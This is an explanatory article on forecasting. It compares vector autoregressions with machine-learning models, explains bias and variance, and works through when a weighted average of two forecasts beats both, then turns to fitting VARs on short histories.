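# Combining a vector autoregression with a machine-learning forecast: when a weighted average beats both

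## Statistical models, learned models, and what bias and variance mean

Time-series forecasting estimates a quantity's future values from its past values, and sometimes from those of related quantities. Its methods fall loosely into two families. Statistical models assume a simple form, usually linear, with a modest number of coefficients to estimate. Learned models, such as neural networks and boosted trees, take most of their form from the data. A forecaster who has one of each can also average their forecasts. The average is called a blend, and the forecasts in it are its component forecasts. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, credit a 1969 article by Bates and Granger with popularising the idea, and consider it well established that combining forecasts improves on the constituent models on average.

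People usually justify averaging a vector autoregression (VAR) with a learned model in terms of bias and variance. Both terms have exact meanings, but forecasters often use them loosely.

### A small forecasting problem

An analyst has two series for the United States, the quarterly percentage changes in household consumption and in disposable income. At the end of a quarter, the analyst wants to forecast consumption growth one and two quarters ahead. The number of periods ahead is called the horizon.

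An ARIMA model (autoregressive integrated moving average) uses only the past of consumption itself. In the notation of Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019), in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, its core is

$$y_t = c + \sum_{i=1}^{p} \phi_i\, y_{t-i} + \sum_{j=1}^{q} \theta_j\, \varepsilon_{t-j} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the value in quarter $t$, $\varepsilon_t$ is the part of it that the model did not predict, and $c$, $\phi$ and $\theta$ are coefficients. The forecast is a weighted sum of recent values and recent errors. If the series wanders or trends, the forecaster first differences it, replacing each value with its change from the previous one, then applies the equation to the changes and adds the forecast changes to the last observed value.

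A VAR brings in income. With one lag, the consumption equation is

$$y_{1,t} = c_1 + \phi_{11}\, y_{1,t-1} + \phi_{12}\, y_{2,t-1} + \varepsilon_{1,t}$$

where $y_1$ is consumption growth and $y_2$ is income growth. Income gets an equation of the same shape with its own coefficients, so influence can run in both directions. The online textbook chapter OTexts' *12.3 Vector autoregressions* gives a case from Australia. The government sent out cash payments in December 2008, retailers reported strong sales, and incomes rose as a consequence. Least squares supplies the coefficients one equation at a time. To look two quarters ahead, the analyst puts the model's own one-quarter forecasts back into the right-hand side. The number of coefficients is $K + pK^2$ for $K$ series and $p$ lags. That makes 6 in this example but 80 for five series with three lags, which is how a VAR, for all its simplicity,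 can overfit too.

A learned model keeps the same inputs and drops the fixed form:

$$y_t = f(y_{t-1}, \dots, y_{t-p}) + \varepsilon_t$$

Once the past values are arranged as columns in a table, any regression algorithm can estimate $f$, as Cerqueira and colleagues point out. A decision tree divides the rows by yes-or-no questions (did income fall by more than 1% last quarter?) and forecasts the average outcome within each group. Boosting adds up many small trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones. A neural network has one or more layers that form weighted sums of their inputs and pass each sum through a nonlinear function, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the training data. Trees and neural networks can both represent a threshold, for instance that income matters to consumption only when it falls, whereas the VAR has the same slope for rises and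 falls.

The line between statistical and learned models is blurry. One of the five "machine learning" methods that Cerqueira and colleagues tested was a penalised linear regression, which is closely related to the autoregression above.

### Bias and variance over repeated training samples

If the economy could run repeatedly from the start, under the same rules but with different shocks, each run would give the analyst a different training sample. The analyst could fit the same method to every sample and use each fitted version to forecast from the same recent readings. The forecasts would differ because the coefficients would differ.

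Wolff, Zackrone and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Horizon Forecasting*, split the expected squared error at horizon $h$ over such samples. For given recent readings,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_{t+h}-\hat y)^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(y_{t+h}-\mu)^2\big]}_{\text{irreducible error}} + \underbrace{\big(\mu-\mathbb{E}_D[\hat y]\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[(\hat y-\mathbb{E}_D[\hat y])^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

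The symbol $\mu$ stands for the best possible forecast from the available information, and $\mathbb{E}_D$ for an average over training samples. Irreducible error is the error that even $\mu$ would make. Bias is the gap between $\mu$ and the method's average forecast. Variance is the scatter of the method's forecasts around their average. The cross-terms vanish because the future shock averages to zero whatever the training sample was, and the forecasts' deviations from their average also average to zero.

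Some invented numbers make this concrete. Let the best possible forecast of consumption growth be 1.0%, and let four training samples produce these forecasts:

| Method | Forecasts (%) | Average | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.160 | 0.005 |
| Flexible model | 0.4, 1.6, 1.3, 0.7 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.225 |

With an irreducible error of 0.300, the simple model's expected squared error is 0.465 and the flexible model's is 0.525. The simple model has the lower error even though it is wrong on average. Variance is roughly inversely proportional to sample size, so doubling the length of the history roughly halves it, while this kind of bias doesn't change. The totals become about 0.463 for the simple model and 0.413 for the flexible model, which now has the lower error.

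A forecaster with only one history cannot observe these terms separately, but researchers who simulate data can. Wolff and colleagues drew 80 independent training samples, each of eight short series, from processes whose equations they knew, and trained neural networks on each sample. One process was a linear autoregression with six lags, originally fitted to annual sunspot numbers. On this process, three of their four ways of producing multi-period forecasts had almost no bias and differed in variance. The worst of the three estimated separate parameters for each horizon, and this extra flexibility did not improve accuracy on a linear process.

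It is tempting to attach "high bias" or "high variance" to a method once and for all. Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, give a reason for caution. By convention, a model that feeds its one-step forecasts back into itself has high bias and low variance, and a separate model for each horizon has the opposite profile. Green and colleagues trained very small networks of both kinds to forecast two steps ahead on ETTm1, a standard benchmark, over 50 random seeds. The network that fed its forecasts back had the lower error at large sample sizes and the higher variance, contrary to its label. For linear models they proved that the two approaches have the same structural bias. (They measure bias from the best forecast that a class of models could give, a slightly different yardstick from the average fitted forecast.)

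### Errors that lean one way

In business use, a biased forecast is persistently too high or too low. The workshop slides *Forecast Quality* (2026) measure this bias by the mean error and give the example of a retailer whose forecasts are always too low and whose shelves keep running empty. The slides also contain the formula "MSE = Bias² + Var", which differs from the decomposition above. It splits the errors of one set of forecasts over time, and its variance term includes the irreducible error.

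A model can have no bias in one of the two senses and a large bias in the other. Suppose a series swings evenly above and below its mean in a pattern predictable from its recent values, and a model always forecasts the mean. The model's errors cancel, so its mean error is zero, but its squared bias is large at every peak and trough.

*Improving Macroeconomic Model Validity and Forecasting Performance with Pooled Country Data* (2022) reports a bias of 0.233 and a variance of 5.63 for a VAR forecasting one quarter ahead, against 0.459 and 5.51 for a recurrent neural network. These figures summarize errors over time and don't measure how either model would have changed with another history. The same table gives a bias and a variance for a survey of professional forecasters, which has no training sample to redraw. A reader could easily confuse the table's figures with bias and variance across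 training samples, and conclude that the VAR is the model with low bias in that sense.

### Rolling origins, MSE and MASE

A forecaster can directly measure total error on data the model has not seen. A close fit to the training data is poor evidence of forecast accuracy, since a model with enough parameters can fit anything. The standard method is the rolling-origin test. The forecaster picks a past date, fits the model on the data up to that date, forecasts the next few periods and records the errors, then moves the date forward and repeats the procedure. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, explains that with a single date, an outlier or a shift in level can make a poor model beat a better one by accident. Cerqueira and colleagues extended the training data one observation at a time from 18 to 1,000, which also showed how each method's ranking changed with the length of the history.

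Two summaries of the errors recur in this literature. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared misses:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2$$

Mean squared error (MSE) penalises large misses heavily because it squares each miss. Misses of 1, 1, 1 and 5 have the same average size as four misses of 2, but their MSE is 7 rather than 4. MSE also depends on units, so a few series with large values can dominate an average over many series.

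Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) for comparisons across series. It divides the mean absolute error by the average one-period change in the training data, which is the error that a no-change forecast would have made there:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}|y_i-\hat y_i|}{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n}|y_t-y_{t-1}|}$$

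A MASE of 2 means the forecast's errors are, on average, about twice as large as those of a one-step no-change forecast in the training data. Percentage errors can't be calculated when the actual value is zero, but MASE can, as long as the training data vary. The denominator always uses one-step errors, even when the forecast is for a longer horizon, so a forecast with a MASE of 1.3 at four quarters can still beat a no-change forecast at that horizon.

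The error measure also affects which forecast looks best. The mean of the possible outcomes minimises expected squared error, and the median minimises expected absolute error. For a series that is zero in most periods, the median is zero, so a forecast of zero every time can score well on MASE but be useless for planning.

### The usual case for pairing

According to the usual argument, a statistical model is stable but too simple, so its error is mostly bias, while a learned model is flexible but overfits a short history, so its error is mostly variance. An average of the two might then balance bias and variance better than either model alone.

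*TimeSynth* (2026) tested forecasters on synthetic oscillating signals and found that linear ones collapsed to a simple oscillation or to the overall average. They looked robust to noise and to shifts in the data only because they had not captured the signals' structure. Linearity alone cannot fully explain this failure, because a linear autoregression with enough lags exactly reproduces a noiseless sum of fixed sine waves.

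On overfitting, Cerqueira and colleagues revisited an earlier comparison in which statistical methods had beaten learned ones on 1,045 monthly series averaging only 118 observations each. They tested 90 longer series and found that the statistical methods again did better when there was little training data, but the learned methods overtook them as the data grew.

More recent results make it harder to define a "short" series, because length alone evidently does not determine which model forecasts better. Wolff and colleagues compared ARIMA with 16 neural-network variants on data from past forecasting competitions. On the monthly series of the M1 competition, ARIMA's error was 0.76 times that of a no-change forecast, and the best network's was 0.81 times. On the monthly series of the M3 competition, which are similar in length, the ratios were 0.85 for ARIMA and 0.70 for the best network.

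Pre-trained models, which are networks trained on many other series and applied to a new one without refitting, weaken the argument further. In the simulations of *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), Google's pre-trained TimesFM-3 had the lowest score against classical models in 22 of 36 combinations of process and series length. Such a model estimates no coefficients from the short history, so it cannot overfit that history. It may still be badly biased if the new series is unlike the ones it was trained on.

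### Do statistical models follow trends and learned models catch jumps?

Zong, Feng and colleagues (2022) report in *CS-NET* that they noticed during development that statistical models such as ARIMA have higher bias and so follow the general trend better, while learned models have higher variance and so predict sudden local changes better. They therefore averaged their network with a VAR. Neither the inference from higher bias to better trend-following nor the one from higher variance to better prediction of sudden changes holds as stated.

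Whether a model follows a trend depends on differencing and on the constant term. A stationary autoregression, one whose mean and variance do not change over time, heads back to its mean. In course notes from Lancaster University, the forecasts of the one-lag version decay to the mean geometrically:

$$\hat y_{T+h} = \mu_y + \phi^h\,(y_T-\mu_y)$$

where $\mu_y$ is the long-run mean of the series. If that mean is 100, the coefficient 0.8 and the latest value 120, the next forecasts are 116, 112.8 and 110.2. Should the series have climbed steadily to 120, the model will still forecast a decline. A stationary VAR does the same for several series at once, sometimes with damped cycles along the way.

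The forecasts of an ARIMA model with one difference and a constant of 2 settle into a straight line that rises by 2 each period. Without the constant, the long-run forecast is a flat line at a non-zero level, according to the textbook section *8.5 Non-seasonal ARIMA models*. A model with one difference therefore extrapolates a trend only if the forecaster includes a constant.

The consumption example shows both mean reversion and a trend. A VAR on percentage changes is stationary, so its growth forecasts return to the average. Adding up those changes gives a level of consumption that rises along a trend, which is not a result of high bias. When a steady trend exists, a model that extrapolates it has less bias than one that reverts to a mean, but some added variance, because the effect of an error in the estimated slope grows with the horizon.

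The claim about sudden changes confuses variance with responsiveness. Variance is how much the forecast would differ across training samples given the same latest readings, while responsiveness is how much it moves when the latest reading changes and the fitted model stays the same. Suppose a series jumps by 10. The no-change forecast moves by the full 10, even though its variance in the bias-variance decomposition is zero because it has no fitted coefficients. The autoregression with a coefficient of 0.8 moves its next forecast by 8. A boosted-tree model may have the highest variance of the three, yet its forecast may not move at all if the jump carries no input across one of its dividing lines. Trees also give flat forecasts beyond the range of their training data, which is a problem when a series jumps to a level it has never reached.

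Reacting to a jump is also easier than forecasting one. On a chart, a no-change forecast seems to catch every jump, but one period late. To forecast a jump before it happens, a model needs an input that gives warning and a functional form that can use it. The warning can be linear. If income falls a quarter before consumption does, the coefficient $\phi_{12}$ lets a VAR forecast the fall in consumption. The warning can also be a threshold, in which case a flexible model helps. Wolff and colleagues simulated a process that moves between two regimes according to its own last value, with hardly any noise, and most of their network strategies forecast it almost perfectly because they had low bias. High variance would also have put jumps into the forecasts, but their timing would have depended on accidents of the training sample. When no input gives any warning, the jump is part of the irreducible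 error, and every model misses it.

Wang and colleagues give a sounder reason for combining different kinds of models. When a series undergoes structural breaks, meaning lasting changes in how it behaves, it can help to combine models that are misspecified in different ways and adapt at different speeds. The statistical model may well adapt faster. After a permanent shift in level, a once-differenced ARIMA model typically moves its forecasts toward the new level within a few periods, while a network that learned a fixed relationship from the old data may keep pulling its forecasts toward the old level until someone retrains it.

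## Deciding whether an average of two forecasts can beat both

Averaging a statistical model's forecast with a machine-learning model's helps to the extent that their errors cancel. How much they cancel depends on the typical size of each model's errors and the correlation between the two sets of errors. From these three numbers, a forecaster can work out whether any weighted average would beat both models, and which weights would do so.

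### The error of a blend

Let $f_1$ be the more accurate of two forecasts, $f_2$ the less accurate one, and $w$ the weight on $f_2$. The blend is

$$f_c = (1-w)\,f_1 + w\,f_2$$

The error of each forecast is the outcome minus the forecast, $e_i = y - f_i$. Because the weights sum to one, the blend's error is the same weighted average of the component errors:

$$e_c = (1-w)\,e_1 + w\,e_2$$

Suppose for now that both sets of errors average zero over time. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be their standard deviations and $\rho$ their correlation. Squaring $e_c$ and taking the average gives the blend's error variance:

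$$V(w) = (1-w)^2 s_1^2 + w^2 s_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\,\rho\, s_1 s_2$$

An equally weighted average multiplies each forecast's error variance by one quarter, so if two forecasts are equally accurate and their errors are uncorrelated, the average has half the error variance of either. Clements (2017) shows in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting* that the lowest error variance a weighted average of two equally accurate forecasts can achieve is $s^2(1+\rho)/2$, where $s^2$ is the error variance of each forecast and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. The average therefore has a lower error variance than either forecast whenever $\rho$ is below one, though at $\rho = 0.9$ the reduction is only 5%.

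When the forecasts differ in accuracy, the weights matter. Bates and Granger's proposal in 1969 was to choose the $w$ that minimises $V$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$-2(1-w)\,s_1^2 + 2w\,s_2^2 + 2(1-2w)\,\rho\, s_1 s_2 = 0$$

and solving for $w$ gives the optimal weight and the variance that goes with it:

$$w^* = \frac{s_1^2 - \rho\, s_1 s_2}{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2\rho\, s_1 s_2}, \qquad V(w^*) = \frac{s_1^2 s_2^2 (1-\rho^2)}{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2\rho\, s_1 s_2}$$

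The denominator is the variance of $e_1 - e_2$, which is positive unless the two errors are always identical. The optimal blend can't be worse than the better forecast, because $w = 0$ is one of the choices. The lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts* state this as a theorem called "Diversification Pays". The theorem applies to weights calculated from the true variances and correlation, but weights estimated from a short record of errors can do worse.

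If the errors don't average to zero, the same algebra works with mean squared errors in place of the variances and the average product of the two errors in place of $\rho s_1 s_2$.

### How high the correlation can be

The numerator of $w^*$ is positive only if

$$\rho < \frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

Moving a little weight to the weaker forecast shifts the blend's error from $e_1$ slightly toward $e_2$. This helps if, when the better forecast misses by 10, the weaker one typically misses by less than 10 in the same direction. On a straight line fitted to the pairs of errors, the weaker forecast's typical miss is $\rho s_2/s_1$ times the better one's. This multiple is below one exactly when the correlation $\rho$ is below $s_1/s_2$.

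Equal weights need a lower correlation. They beat the better forecast if

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(s_1^2 + s_2^2 + 2\rho\, s_1 s_2\right) < s_1^2, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \rho < \frac{3s_1^2 - s_2^2}{2\,s_1 s_2}$$

Both limits on the correlation equal one when the forecasts are equally accurate, but the limit for equal weights falls much faster as $s_2$ grows relative to $s_1$. It reaches zero when $s_2$ is about 1.73 times $s_1$. Once $s_2$ is three times $s_1$, an equal average can't beat the better forecast even if the errors are perfectly negatively correlated.

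If the two forecasts' errors have standard deviations of 10 and 12, the better forecast alone has an error variance of 100. The correlation between the errors must be below 0.83 for the weaker forecast to get a positive weight in the optimal average, and below 0.65 for an equal-weight average to beat the better forecast.

| Error correlation | Optimal weight on the weaker forecast | Variance at optimal weights | Variance at equal weights |
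|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 59 | 61 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 87 | 91 |
| 0.75 | 0.16 | 98 | 106 |
| 0.9 | −0.29 | 98 | 115 |

When the correlation between the two forecasts' errors is 0.5, the choice of weights hardly matters, because equal and optimal weights both reduce the error variance by about a tenth. At 0.75, including the weaker forecast can still help, but it reduces the variance by less than 2% at best, and a simple average has a variance 6% higher than the better forecast alone.

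At a correlation of 0.9, the weaker forecast typically misses by 10.8 in the same direction when the better one misses by 10, so any ordinary average of the two typically lands further from the outcome than the better forecast alone. The optimal combination instead gives the weaker forecast a negative weight. If the better forecast is 100 and the weaker one 110, it gives about 97. The gain is again about 2%, and getting the sign of the weight right requires a precise estimate of the correlation, because at 0.8 the optimal weight would be positive.

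Käso (2020), in *About the theory of simple average forecast combinations*, gives a limit that works for any number of forecasts and requires only the largest and smallest error variances and the average correlation. For the two forecasts here, that limit is 0.39. The simple average is guaranteed to beat both if the correlation is below 0.39, but it also beats both between 0.39 and the exact limit of 0.65. With only two forecasts, there is no reason to prefer Käso's limit to the exact one.

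If the correlation is exactly $s_1/s_2$, the weaker forecast is the better one plus unrelated noise, so no weighted average of the two can improve on the better forecast. Chan and Pauwels (2015), in *Is it optimal to combine forecast with a simple average?*, prove this for any number of such weaker forecasts. This happens whenever one model already makes the best possible use of the available information, because its errors are then unrelated to anything another model could calculate from the same data. If the economy really followed a VAR with known coefficients, a neural network fed the same series could only add noise. Hendry and Clements (2002), in *Pooling of Forecasts*, conclude that gains from combining must come from models that are wrong or poorly estimated, or from a process that has changed.

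### What disagreement guarantees

A second way of writing the blend's error needs no correlation. At any single date, a few lines of algebra give

$$(1-w)\,e_1^2 + w\,e_2^2 - e_c^2 = w(1-w)\,(e_1-e_2)^2$$

The outcome cancels out of $e_1 - e_2$, leaving the difference between the two forecasts. Averaged over many dates, this becomes

$$\text{MSE}_c = (1-w)\,\text{MSE}_1 + w\,\text{MSE}_2 - w(1-w)\,D$$

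where $D$ is the mean of $(f_1-f_2)^2$. The identity is exact for any record of past forecasts, biased or unbiased. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) derived it in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* for averages of any number of neural networks. They called the subtracted term the ambiguity, and pointed out that one can calculate it without knowing the outcomes. If two forecasts for next quarter are 10 apart, their average squared error will be at least 25 whatever happens. Close agreement carries no such information, because both forecasts may be wrong together.

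One of the examples Bates and Granger used to introduce the subject, forecasts of monthly airline passenger miles in 1953, is small enough to check by hand. One forecast came from exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives recent ones more weight, and the other came from an ARIMA model. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reprints the monthly errors. The two forecasts had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, and their equal-weight average had one of 150. $D$, calculated from the monthly figures, is about 168, and the average component MSE of 192 minus a quarter of 168 is 150, as the identity requires. The error correlation, calculated without subtracting the mean errors, is about 0.56, far below the limit of 0.96 for these two MSEs.

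The example is only weak evidence that the blend is better. The blend had a smaller error than both components in only two of the twelve months. In July, exponential smoothing was 24 too high and the ARIMA model 10 too low, and that month alone accounts for more than half of $D$. Without July, the MSE is 162 for exponential smoothing, 196 for the ARIMA model and 159 for the blend, so the blend barely beats exponential smoothing.

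With weights between zero and one, the subtracted term is never negative, so the blend's MSE can't exceed the weighted average of the component MSEs. That average is higher than the better component's MSE, so the blend can still do worse than the better component. Brown, Wyatt and colleagues (2004), in *Diversity Creation Methods*, describe the benefit as an improvement over picking one of the forecasts at random, which is a fair comparison for a forecaster who doesn't know which model is better. A forecaster with a good record of both models' past performance should hold a blend to a higher standard.

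Rearranging the identity shows what beating the better component takes:

$$\text{MSE}_2 - \text{MSE}_1 < (1-w)\,D$$

An equal-weighted average beats both forecasts if the gap between their MSEs is less than half of $D$, the mean squared difference between the forecasts. Some positive weight on the weaker forecast helps if the gap is less than $D$. These conditions are equivalent to the two correlation limits, but they can be checked directly from a spreadsheet of past forecasts and their errors. With error standard deviations of 10 and 12, the gap is 44. $D$ is 124 at a correlation of 0.5, so equal weights beat both forecasts. At 0.75, $D$ is 64, so the weaker forecast helps only if it gets less than equal weight. At 0.9, $D$ is 28, and no positive weight on the weaker forecast helps.

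More disagreement between forecasts doesn't always improve their average. Adding random noise with a variance of 4 to one of two equally weighted forecasts raises the subtracted disagreement term by 1, but it also raises the average component MSE by 2, so the blend's MSE rises by 1. Krogh and Vedelsby faced this trade-off when they trained five networks to reproduce a square wave from 200 examples. They withheld a different 40 examples from each network to make the networks differ, expecting each to lose some accuracy. The average of the five did no better than when every network had all the examples, and in other set-ups withholding examples could help or hurt.

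### A biased VAR and a variable network

The limits on correlation apply to total errors. Separating out the reducible error, which is the squared bias plus the variance, helps connect these limits to bias and variance.

Suppose a VAR has a bias of 3 and a variance of 1, and a neural network has no bias and a variance of 9. Their reducible errors are 10 and 9. Suppose also that the two vary independently from one training sample to another. If $v$ is the weight on the VAR, the blend's reducible error is

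$$(3v)^2 + v^2\cdot 1 + (1-v)^2\cdot 9 = 10v^2 + 9(1-v)^2$$

This reaches its minimum of about 4.7 at $v = 9/19$, or about 0.47. At that weight, the blend has a squared bias of 2.0 and a variance of 2.7. It is more biased than the network and more variable than the VAR, yet it has about half the reducible error of either. Equal weights do almost as well, at 4.75.

For equal weights, the decomposition that Brown and colleagues describe separates the sources of the gain. With biases $b_1$ and $b_2$, variances $v_1$ and $v_2$, and a covariance $c$ between the two forecasts across training samples, the blend's reducible error is

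$$\left(\frac{b_1+b_2}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{v_1+v_2}{4} + \frac{c}{2}$$

The example gives 2.25 + 2.5 + 0. The zero is optimistic because a forecaster normally fits both models to the same history, so one unusual quarter can push both forecasts too high or both too low. If the correlation between their sampling variations were 0.5, $c$ would be 1.5 and the best weighted average would have a reducible error of about 5.5.

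A forecaster who measures accuracy on real outcomes sees a smaller percentage improvement, because irreducible error adds the same amount to every forecast's total. If the irreducible error is 20, the network's total is 29 and the best blend's is 24.7, a reduction of about 15%. If it is 100, the same models and weights give totals of 109 and 104.7, a reduction of about 4%.

### Why errors move together

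Irreducible error also makes the errors of different models correlate. When a strike or a tax change that no model could foresee lowers consumption by 2%, every model's forecast is 2% too high, in addition to its other errors. Elliott (2011), in *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict*, writes each forecast's error as a shared shock plus an individual part. The variance of the shared shock adds the same amount to $s_1^2$, $s_2^2$ and the covariance $\rho s_1 s_2$, so it cancels out of both the numerator and the denominator of $w^*$. Larger shocks therefore push the correlation toward one without changing the optimal weights.

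A high error correlation is therefore not enough to rule out a blend. In the example where the VAR and the network vary independently, the correlation is about 0.68 when the irreducible error is 20 and 0.91 when it is 100. In the second case, the two models are almost equally accurate overall, so both get a positive weight as long as the correlation is below 0.995, and the optimal weight on the VAR is still 0.47. With standard deviations of 10 and 12, by contrast, a correlation of 0.9 was too high. A forecaster has to compare the correlation with the ratio of the smaller error standard deviation to the larger.

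Shared shocks reduce the relative gain from getting the weights right. Elliott simulated three forecasts whose errors, apart from the shared shock, had variances of 1, 5 and 5, so that the optimal weight on the first was 0.75. When the shared shock had a standard deviation of 1, equal weights had an MSE 26% higher than that of weights estimated from past errors. At a standard deviation of 3 the difference was 2%, and from 4 upward equal weights had a slightly lower MSE, because estimating the weights added more error than better weights could remove.

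The shocks also accumulate as the forecast horizon lengthens. For an autoregression with one lag and a coefficient of 0.8, the irreducible error is 2.3 times as large four periods ahead as one period ahead. Unless the models' reducible errors grow as fast, a blend's percentage gain will be smaller at longer horizons.

Two models can share errors beyond those caused by unforeseeable shocks. Wang and colleagues note that component forecasts rarely fall on opposite sides of the outcome, because forecasters usually build them from overlapping data with similar methods. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, tried to measure this shared error in a long-running survey of professional forecasters. They took every pair who had forecast US real GDP in at least 40 of the same quarters. To remove the shared shock, they estimated the forecastable part of GDP growth with a one-lag autoregression.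 The remaining errors were positively correlated in every pair, and the variances within a pair were usually similar. Some of that correlation may come from the method, since any error in the autoregression's estimate is common to all the forecasters. A VAR and a boosted-tree model may also differ more than two economists who read the same news.

Combining forecasts also gives little protection against an unexpected break in the series during the period they cover. Hendry and Clements observe that most forecasts fail in the same direction when this happens. The argument for combining models that adapt at different speeds applies to the periods after the break.

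Giving the models different inputs is one way to lower the correlation between their errors. Hendry and Clements analyse two regressions that each omit the variable the other uses. When the two variables are unrelated, an equal average always beats the worse regression, and it beats the better one if the better one's reducible error is more than a third of the worse one's. This is the equal-weight limit at a correlation of zero, applied to reducible errors.

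But suppose the VAR uses income and a network uses a survey of consumer confidence that is unrelated to income. An equal average halves the effect that each model found. In a stable economy with enough data, one model with both inputs would forecast better. Clements credits Granger with the general point that combining forecasts isn't the same as combining the information behind them. Averaging makes more sense when the history is too short to estimate the larger model well.

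### Biases in the same and in opposite directions

Averaging does not reduce a bias that both models share. If the network in the example had the same bias of 3 as the VAR, its reducible error would be 18 and the VAR's would still be 10. The best blend would put a weight of only 0.1 on the network and have a reducible error of 9.9. If the network's bias were −3 instead, its own reducible error would still be 18, but the best blend's would be about 2.2 because most of the bias would cancel.

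Opposite biases explain why a blend beats both forecasts in another of Bates and Granger's examples, which Clements revisits using a later analysis with Hendry. A straight-line trend and an exponential trend were fitted to an annual output index for the gas, electricity and water sector, and each was re-estimated every year to forecast the next from 1950 to 1965. The straight line was too low by 2.1 index points on average, and the exponential trend was too high by 1.1. The sum of squared errors was 263.3 for the straight line and 84.4 for the exponential trend. A blend with a weight of 0.16 on the straight line reduced the sum to 78.8. An equal average, calculated from the same errors, would have raised it to about 110.

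A forecaster could have corrected each forecast at the time by adding the average of that model's past errors. This correction reduced the exponential trend's sum of squared errors to 77.0, below that of the blend. No weighted average with positive weights on both corrected forecasts did better. The optimal weight on the straight line was now −0.22, which gave a sum of 72.6. This small improvement relied on hindsight, as did the original weight of 0.16, because both weights were calculated from the complete set of errors.

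If one model forecasts too high on average and the other too low, a forecaster should correct each model's mean error before checking whether combining them still helps. The correction removes only the constant part of a bias, so combining the VAR with a network that follows peaks and troughs more closely can still improve on the VAR alone.

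## Fitting the VAR to a short history

A VAR fitted to a short history may have high variance, although the usual argument for combining it with a machine-learning forecast assumes that it is the more stable of the two. With $K$ series and $p$ lags, each equation has $1 + Kp$ coefficients, one for the constant and one for each of the $p$ lags of every series. With 100 weeks of data on 20 series and four lags, each equation has 81 coefficients to estimate from only 96 weeks, because the first four weeks can serve only as lagged values.

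A result for least squares gives a rough idea of the cost. If an equation has the right form, estimating its $m$ coefficients from $T$ observations multiplies its expected squared error on new data by about

$$1 + \frac{m}{T-m-1}$$

compared with knowing the coefficients exactly. With one lag ($m = 21$, $T = 99$) the factor is about 1.3, and with four lags ($m = 81$, $T = 96$) it is about 6.8. For the four-lag VAR to forecast better, the three extra lags would have to remove more than 80% of the error that the one-lag equation would make with known coefficients. An autoregression on four lags of a single series has five coefficients and a factor of only 1.06.

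The formula assumes independent Gaussian predictors. Lagged values of economic series are not independent and may not be Gaussian, so it is only a guide here. It does allow for new predictor values that differ from those in the training data, which makes a large difference. If the training values recurred, the factor for four lags would be $1 + m/T$, or 1.8. Rosset (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, proved that least-squares forecasts have higher bias and variance when predictors are randomly drawn than when they are fixed.

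A VAR fitted to a short history can forecast just as badly on real data. Bańbura, Giannone and Reichlin (2010), in *Large Bayesian Vector Auto Regressions*, forecast US employment, consumer prices and the federal funds rate (the central bank's main interest rate) from 1971 to 2003, re-estimating every month on the latest ten years of data. Their seven-series VAR with 13 lags had 92 coefficients per equation. When it was fitted by least squares, its MSE for employment one month ahead was 7.56 times that of a random walk with drift, which forecasts the latest value plus the average past change. The formula gives about 7.6 for 107 usable months. The close match is partly luck, because the formula compares the VAR with a perfectly known model rather than a random walk.

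A VAR fitted to such a short history adds little to a weighted average. If the four-lag autoregression has the right form and its estimation errors are unrelated to those of the 81-coefficient VAR, the optimal weight on the VAR is about 1%.

### Fewer series and fewer lags

The simplest remedy is a smaller model. A VAR with five series and two lags has 11 coefficients per equation, and with 98 usable weeks the factor falls to 1.13. The smaller model can be biased if it leaves out a useful series or lag.

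In *Forecasting With Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*, Litterman (1986) simulated this trade-off with six predictors whose true coefficients tended to shrink from the first to the sixth. With 13 observations and a noisy outcome, least squares estimated the coefficients with a mean squared error of 0.90 using only the first predictor and 4.23 using all six. With 31 observations and very little noise, using all six was better, with an error of 0.010 against 0.516 for the first alone. Choosing predictors by significance tests gave an error of 1.87 in the noisy case, about twice that of keeping only the first predictor.

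Information criteria automate the choice of lags by charging for each coefficient. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) for a VAR is

$$\text{BIC}(p) = \ln|\hat\Sigma_p| + \frac{\ln T}{T}\,(K + pK^2)$$

where $\hat\Sigma_p$ is the covariance matrix of the residuals, and its determinant measures their overall size. The forecaster calculates the BIC for each candidate $p$ on the same weeks and takes the lowest. The Akaike criterion (AIC) has 2 in place of $\ln T$, so at 96 weeks it charges less than half as much per coefficient. In the seven-series VAR of Bańbura and colleagues, letting the BIC choose the lags cut the employment ratio from 7.56 to 0.76.

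Both criteria fail in the 20-series example. With four lags, fitting each equation's 81 coefficients to 96 weeks leaves 15 degrees of freedom, fewer than the number of series. The residual covariance matrix then has a determinant of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so both criteria select four lags, the worst choice available. The forecaster has to cap the number of lags before applying either criterion.

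A single lag length for the whole system is also crude. Estima, a maker of econometrics software, notes in its documentation that choosing a separate length for every pair of series means $K^2$ choices for $K$ series, which makes a complete search effectively impossible. Twenty series would require 400 choices. Litterman objected to cutting off lags at all, because a cut after lag four treats the fourth coefficient as completely unknown and the fifth as exactly zero, which doesn't match what anyone actually knows.

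### Differencing and detrending

Two unrelated series that both wander or trend can look closely related in levels. Differencing removes much of this risk. It also reduces the number of coefficients. A VAR in levels with $p$ lags is equivalent to one in changes with $p-1$ lags plus a term in last period's levels. Fitting the VAR in changes alone drops that term, which saves $K$ coefficients per equation, one for each series.

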